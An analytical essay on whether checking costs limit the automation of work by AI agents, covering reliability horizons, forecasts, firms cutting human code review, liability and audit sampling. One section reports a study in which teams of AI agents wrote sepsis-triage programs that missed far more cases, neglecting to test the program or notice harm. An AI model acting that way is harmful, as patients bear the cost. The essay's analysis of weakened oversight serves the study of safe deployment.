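Forecasters often use trends in time horizons to predict when work will be automated. They estimate when agents will complete tasks of a given length with a 50% success rate, note that an attempt will cost a few percent of human pay, and infer that firms will delegate such tasks to agents at about that time. The last step needs the most support, because a firm pays the full cost of delegation, not just the price of an attempt.

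### Retrying the failures

The 2026 analysis behind the 3% figure defends this step by arguing that cost doesn't limit automation beyond the limits already set by agents' ability, because a company can cap its spending on each attempt, retry the failures it has identified, and still save money. On this view, METR's trend lines show the length of tasks that agents can do cheaply. The analysis also suggests, more tentatively, that companies could choose to automate only the tasks they expect an agent to get right.

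The argument seems right about the price of computing, but it depends on the word "identified". Let c be the price of an attempt and v the cost of finding out whether it succeeded, both as shares of the human's price, and let p be the success rate. If checks are perfect and attempts are independent, the agent is cheaper than the human when

```
(c + v)/p < 1,   or   v < p − c
```

If an attempt costs 3% of the human price (c) and succeeds 50% of the time (p), the agent saves nothing once checking each attempt costs 47% of the human price. On METR's tasks, a program checks attempts for free, so each success costs 6% of the human price. In GDPval, a review cost 24% as much as the expert's work, which would raise the cost per success to 54%. If the agent always fails on half the tasks, then at that review cost the firm does best to check one attempt and pay the human if it fails, for an average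 of 77% of the human price per task.

The agent is still cheaper in all of these cases, so automation may still pay. But the saving falls from 94% to 46% or 23%, and fewer firms will reorganize their work for the smaller amount. In other cases, checking the work eliminates the saving. The German company's staff built their own version of the current-account software to judge the vendor's, which cost about as much as the work they were checking.

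### How long higher reliability takes

A firm can also wait until agents are reliable enough to use unchecked. The constant-hazard rule gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Solving it for task length gives the horizon at any success rate p, where h is the 50% horizon:

```
horizon at p = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2
```

At 99%, the multiplier is 0.0145, so the horizon is 69 times shorter than at 50%. If horizons at every level of reliability double every D months, an agent that does a task half the time today will reach success rate p on it after

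```
wait = D × log2(h / horizon at p)
```

A factor of 69 is 6.1 doublings. METR's latest horizons double about every 3.6 months, while METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time since GPT-2 at 196 days, or about 6.4 months. The last column applies the rule to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the same as the best recent models.

| Success rate | Horizon is shorter by a factor of | Wait if D is 3 months | Wait if D is 3.6 | Wait if D is 7 | Horizon of a 40-hour model |
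| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 3.1 | 5 months | 6 months | 11 months | 13 hours |
| 90% | 6.6 | 8 months | 10 months | 19 months | 6 hours |
| 99% | 69 | 18 months | 22 months | 43 months | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 693 | 28 months | 34 months | 66 months | 3.5 minutes |

If the rule and the recent trend both hold, agents will complete week-long tasks 99% of the time by about the autumn of 2028.

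Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the rule predicts. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, as tdko, a commenter on a forecasting thread, pointed out when the model was released. Its 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long, whereas the rule predicts a ratio of 3.1. Agents evidently fail on short tasks more often than a constant hazard implies, perhaps because they can't do some tasks at all, even ones that take a person little time.

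The misfit matters most at a 99% success rate, where nobody has measurements. METR's logistic curve and the Weibull curve can both match GPT-5's two horizons exactly, but they imply very different horizons at higher success rates.

| Curve | 99% horizon is shorter by a factor of | 99% horizon of a 40-hour model | Wait if D is 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 69 | 35 minutes | 22 months |
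| METR's logistic curve | 280 | 9 minutes | 29 months |
| Weibull curve, κ = 0.67 | 570 | 4 minutes | 33 months |

The horizons differ by a factor of eight, which is three doublings, so at this rate of growth the waits differ by only 11 months. Errors in the human times matter little for the same reason. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in them could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change the waits by about four months.

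GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 is uncertain. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, success rates hardly fall across those tasks, and a small change in GPT-5's ability could move its 80% horizon far from 25 minutes. METR's curve also has only two parameters, so better results on long tasks can flatten it and lower an agent's 80% horizon even if the agent has become no worse at short ones.

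METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If a setup mistake made 2% of them impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. All the waits above assume that horizons at high reliability will follow a similar trend, which METR expects because its 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

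The success rate a buyer needs depends on the cost of an escaped defect, and it can be below 99%. In the running example, where an escaped defect costs $500, dropping the human check saves money once about 95% of attempts are sound. If the defect costs $5,000, the threshold rises to about 99.6%. Under the constant-hazard rule, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an agent that starts at 50% reaches the threshold in 14 months if a defect costs $500 and in 26 months if it costs $5,000.

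### Reliability on real requests

These waits are calculated from benchmark horizons, but agents do worse on much of the work people give them. METR found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but from different levels. In its 2025 comparison, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If horizons double every 3.6 months, operating a computer by sight lags software by 19 to 24 months.

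OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides some of the most detailed figures from real work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had done what the company's researchers asked. In the preceding six months, over half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI updated the figures in November. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that from March to October, the share of tasks agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The October rate on the longer tasks is higher than the March rate on tasks half as long. If the requests were comparable, the length of task that agents could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

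That is fast growth from a much lower level. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of a few hours, not a week. Success rates for different kinds of work also differed widely from the average. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with forecasts at 80% success. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. These estimates were 33 times the same models' horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times their horizon at Google. For the best model available on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

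A factor of 33 to 41 would delay a forecast by about a year and a half if the two horizons grew equally fast. Naam argues that they don't, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Agents can get much better at tasks they sometimes complete and still not be reliable enough to work unchecked.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, though. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from other benchmarks. Some of the researchers' requests may also have been impossible for people as well as agents, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of them were, an agent would need to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and under the constant-hazard rule its horizon would look 3.7 times shorter than it is.

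### Costs that delay automation and costs that cap it

Cost per success leaves out some costs that will shrink as agents improve, so these only delay automation. It also leaves out human work that each job requires however good the agent is, which limits how much automation can save. The running example includes both.

| Assumptions | Full cost per accepted job |
| --- | --- |
| As before: $3 attempts, half of them sound, human check | $102 |
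| Attempts are free | $97 |
| Attempts cost $3 and 90% are sound | $46 |
| Attempts cost $3 and 99% are sound | $39 |
| Attempts are free and all are sound | $35 |
| The same, with a $1 automatic check instead of the human one | $16 |

Cheaper and better agents can bring the cost down from $102 to $35 but no further, because the $35 pays for people to specify, supervise and review the job. A human worwho gets the same instructions and check costs at least $135, so the agent can save at most about three quarters of the labor. GDPval's review times imply a similar limit. The limit holds until somebody automates or drops the review.

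A cost can move from one group to the other. The $15 for specification may shrink if agents learn to find context themselves. Review can become a fixed cost if the law requires a licensed person to approve the result whatever its quality.

Before dropping a review, the buyer also needs a long run of checked jobs without a defect. If an undetected defect costs $5,000, the buyer needs about 670 defect-free jobs in a row to be 95% confident that the agent is reliable enough, and checking them costs more than $13,000.

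Automating the review depends on whether models can judge work, the area where their progress has been weakest. Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's November update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

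Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy, and warns that progress in other work may not have sped up in the same way. A forecast that applies the trend in software to work that is hard to check can therefore be wrong for two reasons. Agents may improve more slowly at that work, and each result costs more to review.

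### More work for reviewers

The number of jobs can grow even if savings per job are capped. When work becomes cheaper, customers order more of it, and total demand for people who can judge it may rise.

GDPval's experts would take 673 hours to do 100 tasks by hand. If agents do them all and every draft is good, the reviews take 182 hours. But if the lower price leads customers to order 500 tasks, the reviews take 908 hours, more than the experts worked before. Review time equals the original 673 hours at about 371 tasks. If half the drafts fail and need another attempt, each accepted task takes two reviews on average, and that number falls to about 185.

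In general, if the price of a task falls in proportion to the labor it requires, total expert hours rise when a 1% price cut increases orders by more than 1% (a price elasticity of demand above 1). When prices fall, people may want much more software but hardly any more tax returns. Where demand grows, reviewers can become scarce, so their pay rises or drafts wait for review. In either case, the price of computing has little effect on how much work gets finished.

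The use of agents can grow quickly. Before June 2026, the agents used by OpenAI's research staff ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

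### Growth estimates that adjust for failure

Some economic forecasts already use a more realistic saving. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, over ten years:

```
productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving
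                  = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%
```

The 14.4% combines labor's share of the cost of a task with an average labor saving of 27%, found in experiments that timed people working with AI. Because the experiments timed whole tasks, the 27% already accounts for much of the time spent checking and correcting the AI's work. If Acemoglu had used a labor saving of 97%, as a 3% cost ratio suggests, the gain would have been about 2.4%.

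Correcting the cost per task therefore changes this forecast by a factor of less than four. Updating the share of tasks could change it more, because the 4.6% dates from before agents could do a day's work and is surely too low now.

Anthropic had estimated that current models, if widely adopted, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. Its January 2026 Economic Index report lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks the model fails at.

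Multiplying the time saved by the success rate is much like dividing a cost by the success rate, and it also leaves out checking time. Suppose AI saves 80 minutes on a 100-minute task when it works, and it works two times in three. The average saving is then 53 minutes. If somebody also spends 27 minutes checking each result, the same share of the task as in GDPval, the saving falls to 26 minutes. If every task needed that much checking, the estimate would halve again. Many tasks need less, so the true correction is probably smaller.

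### The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects far more than a point or two of extra growth. Its model originally used METR's time horizons to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028.

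The group has since become more critical of time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how often the uplift minus one doubles, so a speedup of 1.5 would be followed by 2, 3 and 5. An accurate measure of uplift already accounts for the time engineers spend instructing agents and checking their work.

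The group shortened its forecasts sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

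Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% in even the group's most aggressive forecast.

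They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
| --- | --- |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating "research taste", or skill at choosing what to work on | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research speedup gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
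| Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating employees' own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The criticism of cost per success applies least to METR's estimate of overall progress. Anthropic's researchers had to specify, check and repair their agents' work to make that progress, so the speedup already accounts for that work. The speedup is also more impressive than it looks, because research depends on computing as well as labor, and making employees 1.7 times as productive would make progress less than 1.7 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

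The estimate has other weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. The ECI also measures progress by benchmark scores, which favor work that a program can check.

Employees' reports of uplift from AI should in principle account for the time spent checking its output, but people misjudge their uplift, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic.

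The extrapolation from Anthropic's automated tasks is more open to error, because the share of tasks automated isn't the share of human time saved. If agents take over 90% of tasks, but reviewing that work and doing the remaining tasks still takes half of the researchers' former hours, the researchers are only twice as productive.

A Superhuman AI Researcher would by definition need no human reviewer, so forecasting one in 2027 means expecting AI to match the best researchers' judgment within about a year. In November, models designed evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. This counts against the forecast, but not strongly, because METR tested public models, the leading companies have better ones, and AI's judgment may improve as abruptly as its programming did.

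A speedup inside an AI company is weak evidence about other employers, so the forecast for all white-collar work needs further support. An AI company can test many research ideas by training a model and measuring the result, while a law firm may not learn for years that a contract was badly drafted. But a company with superhuman AI researchers could also have them work on automating review, which might soon lift the cap on savings elsewhere.

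## Pressure to cut human oversight

A firm can also raise the cap on its savings without better AI by reviewing less. In the running example, the firm sees costs of about $57 per accepted job with the human check. Attempts account for $5 of that, specification and supervision for $15, and human checking for $36. Checking is the obvious place to save, and its share of the visible cost grows as attempts get cheaper. The visible cost excludes the $45 in escaped defects, which doesn't appear on any bill when the firm accepts the work.

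Replacing the human check with the automatic one cuts the visible cost per job from $57 to $21. If the firm accepts 1,000 jobs a month and defects take six months to surface, it will record savings of about $214,000 before the first extra defect comes to light. By then, the work already in use will contain extra defects that will eventually cost about $420,000.

### Who pays for an escaped defect

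The calculation changes again if the firm doesn't bear the whole loss. The table leaves out the $15 for specification and supervision, which is the same either way.

| Cost per accepted job | Human check | Automatic check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the firm, if it pays all $500 per defect | $87 | $122 |
| To the firm, if it pays $255 | $65 | $65 |
| To the firm, if it pays $100 | $51 | $29 |
| To others, if the firm pays $100 | $36 | $92 |

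A firm that pays $100 per defect saves $22 a job by dropping the human check, while other people lose $56. Dropping the check saves the firm money whenever it bears less than about half of the loss from defects, even if it judges the agent correctly and wishes no one harm.

Employees can face the same incentive. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, for example, workers bear only part of what a failure costs their employer.

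### Overestimating the agent

Firms and workers can also check too little by mistake. The 33.5 minutes per draft that Lijo's reviewer loses by underestimating errors tenfold (m = 10, with k = 5 minutes to find a defect) combine a saving and a larger cost:

```
checking time saved = k × ln m             = 11.5 minutes
added later harm    = k × (m − 1)          = 45 minutes
net loss            = k × (m − 1 − ln m)   = 33.5 minutes
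```

The reviewer stops 11.5 minutes too early and leaves ten times as many defects. A timesheet records the minutes saved but not the 45 minutes of later harm. The loss is smaller if the error rate seems so low that the reviewer skips the check altogether.

In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer of financial briefs missed errors because it checked fewer figures. When the instructions gave the drafts' error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions were accurate. The misinformed reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so wrong figures got through only when it looked up no such line.

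The experiment used one model and 40 drafts per condition, and the 95% interval for the increase in escapes runs from 10 to 35 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence about AI reviewers that work from a stated error rate, but not about people.

The human version of this problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. It could explain why the consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities finished faster and were wrong more often. But Lijo points out that even people who knew the model's error rate might have checked very little, because a wrong answer in an experiment has few consequences. A study that varied the stakes, or told participants the error rate, could separate these explanations. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* cites research in which people relied more on AI advice for harder, less predictable tasks,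 even when the AI was less accurate on them. It also cites evidence that checking weakens under time pressure and mental load.

A check can look like a waste of money when the reviewer's attention fades. Suppose 95% of attempts in the running example are sound. A reviewer who catches 90% of the bad ones finds 4.5 defects per 100 checks, at $444 each, which is slightly less than the $500 that an escaped defect costs. If the reviewer gets bored and catches only 54%, each defect found costs $741. A manager who looks at these figures would drop the check, although it would be worth paying for if the reviewer became attentive again.

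### Firms that have cut human code review

The pressure is easiest to see in software. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that over the past year at Meta, code per change rose 106% and changes per developer rose 51%, which implies about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting.

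*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software according to 45% of respondents, and 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code the agents had written. Only 26% were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies see human review as a bottleneck.

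StrongDM, which makes security software, forbids people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains that specifications and test scenarios guide the agents instead, and that when engineers still do work themselves, they should ask why a model isn't doing it. McCarthy also suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer, which is more than a typical American software engineer earns in a day. The developer Simon Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, compares the method to a "dark factory", where robots work without lights because nobody needs to see.

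OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a team whose members may review code but don't have to. Agents do almost all of the reviewing and revise each change until every agent reviewer approves it. According to Tessl, a software company that interviewed team member Lopopolo, the team came to trust the code's quality out of necessity, after a third engineer joined and the agents' changes began to arrive faster than the team could review them.

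The best evidence on results comes from Anthropic's Claude Code team, whose product writes about 90% of its own code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the goal is for most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without causing more incidents or more changes that the team has to undo. Agents look for bugs, other agents vote on each finding, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always need a person. New features go to Anthropic's staff before the public, and the team can switch them off quickly.

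From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These results are encouraging, and the team is measuring the right kind of thing. Wang says a rise in reverts or incidents would mean that the team had only moved human time, not saved it. But if the number of changes had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20%. Reverts also exclude bugs that the team fixed with a further change and bugs that nobody has found yet. Models improved over the same months too, so the new process may not account for all of the improvement.

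Code review also teaches people how the software works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's statement that nobody has a complete mental model of the code. If agents later fail in a way that only people can fix, people who don't know the code will need longer to fix it.

### Teams of agents

When agents check one another's work, each can leave a problem for someone else to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no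 program could do both.

Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than that of programs written by the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and about 5 points or less for two other models. The teams appeared to do better on the budget measure because programs that treat fewer patients cost less, though they also miss more cases.

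In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A buyer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the agents' records for signs of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes a problem is someone else's. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole sepsis program, notice harm, or try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviors. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

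Using dedicated agents, fellow programmers or the manager as additional reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. The study covers only Claude models and tasks with conflicting goals, but it suggests that a firm replacing human reviewers with agents should make one agent responsible for the finished product.

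### Do checking costs slow deployment?

One of two opposing views is that expensive checking will slow the deployment of autonomous AI, and the February 2026 cost model discussed earlier supports it. Human review accounts for 45–70% of an agent's cost at plausible settings, so firms have reason to give agents short, well-defined jobs and review each result. Long unsupervised runs are rarely profitable, which gives safety researchers more time.

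The same analysis simulates two firms that each start with 100 clients and do ten jobs a month for each client. Only one firm checks its agents' work. Skipping the checks is more profitable at first. But even if only 10% of the clients who notice a bad result in a given month leave, the firm that checks has earned more in total after about 15 months.

This delay may be short. The model projected that agents would reach a 50% time horizon of 40 hours in November 2027, but the best recent AI models already have one of about that length. The analysis also lists cases where losing clients wouldn't discipline a firm, such as work that clients buy once a year and work that the firm uses internally. An AI reviewer might work well enough for a firm to keep its clients but still miss subtle misbehavior. And if running agents becomes very cheap, letting them retry unsupervised will cost less than paying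 someone to watch them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes the opposite case, that expensive verification encourages firms to deploy agents without it. In its model, a firm automates a task when that costs less than a human's wage, and verifies the result only when verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend. The cost of verification is

```
cost to verify = wage × time until errors show / stock of human experience
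```

More computing doesn't directly lower the cost of verification, so more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms profit from automating these tasks while other people bear some of the harm. Verification also produces tools and knowledge that benefit other firms. Since each firm pays for its own checks but gets only part of the benefit, firms check too little.

Automating junior work makes this worse over time because fewer people gain the experience needed to review work later. Using AI to verify AI can also make it worse, because more work counts as verified while errors that both models miss get through.

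The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how large or fast these effects are. It also assumes that human experience limits verification, which isn't true of all work. Nobody has to read a proof that a proof assistant's kernel has checked, and even in the paper's account, agents are safe to use where checking is easy.

Which view is right for a given job probably depends on how soon someone notices a failure and whether that person can make the firm pay. A client who finds errors within weeks can leave, but some errors cause no trouble for years. In software, the evidence so far supports the view that firms will cut human checks. The teams at StrongDM, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to expensive review by doing less of it rather than slowing down their agents. At Anthropic, less review doesn't seem to have led to more reverts per change.

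### Making firms bear the cost

Liability raises the share of the loss that a firm pays. In the running example, the firm keeps the human check as long as it expects to pay more than $255 of each $500 loss, so partial liability can be enough. But someone has to trace the harm to the firm, which is difficult when errors are discovered late or cause small losses for many people. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that dropping human review disrupts how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this.

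Passing the liability on to employees may not help. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* finds that changing workers' incentives can have uneven effects, so a stronger incentive doesn't always leave the employer better off.

Insurance would turn a late, uncertain loss into a bill the firm sees now. If the firm were liable for the full $500, a fair premium would be $45 per accepted job with the human check and $115 with the automatic one. Dropping the human check would then visibly raise the firm's costs. This works only if the insurer knows how the firm checks its work. If firms pay the same premium whichever check they use, dropping the human check again appears to save $36.

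*Some Simple Economics of AGI* therefore recommends standard incident reports and records that insurers can audit. It also says that a few firms with enough capital to cover large losses might come to dominate. Insurers would also face the problem of rare, large losses.

### Sampling and earning the right to skip review

A firm that can't afford to check everything can have people check a random sample. In the running example, 23% of the work that passes the automatic check is bad. Having a person check 100 of these jobs would cost $2,000 and find about 21 defects, give or take eight. Adding a human check to every job that passes is worthwhile if more than about 5% are bad, so this sample would be enough to decide whether to add one.

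Sampling is much worse at finding rare catastrophic errors. If one job in 1,000 contains such an error, 100 audits have only about a 10% chance of including one of those jobs. A firm can improve its chances of finding one by auditing more of the jobs that could do the most harm.

To stop checking altogether, a firm needs evidence that the error rate is below q*, the rate at which checking costs more than it saves. If the true rate is q, the chance of n clean audits in a row is (1 − q)^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when q equals q*, which gives

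```
clean audits needed = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q*) ≈ 3/q*
```

This is the source of the 352 clean audits needed when q* is 0.85%. If q* is 0.1%, a firm needs almost 3,000.

The test is strict, since an agent that makes errors in 0.4% of drafts, less than half the threshold, would get through 352 audits without a defect only 24% of the time. The rule also assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch 54%, as in the third Magentic-UI study, the firm needs about 650 clean audits. But a firm that already checks every job can collect this evidence at almost no extra cost by recording what its reviewers find.

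Lijo's experiment includes a case where review was unnecessary. An inexpensive model wrote 140 financial briefs without introducing any errors. If the briefs are treated as independent, the model's error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence, under the 4.5% threshold for review at the costs Lijo had set. That assumption is generous, because the briefs drew on only 20 sets of company filings. An AI reviewer looked up every figure in 20 of the drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the briefs without review, and took 3.2 times as long.

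### When less human checking makes sense

Less human checking is also reasonable when errors are cheap to undo. If a quick rollback cut the loss per escaped defect from $500 to $200, the automatic check would be cheaper than the human one even for a firm that paid the whole loss. Much of the Claude Code team's case depends on errors being cheap to undo, which is true of a faulty button in an app but not of stolen data or a payment that nobody can recover.

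A firm can also safely drop human checks when a program can verify everything that matters about the result. For other work, it should first have a long record of clean audits on similar jobs. The $500 in these calculations has to include losses to customers and outsiders. A firm that counts only its own $100 loss would conclude that it can stop checking even though the agent is still wrong half the time.
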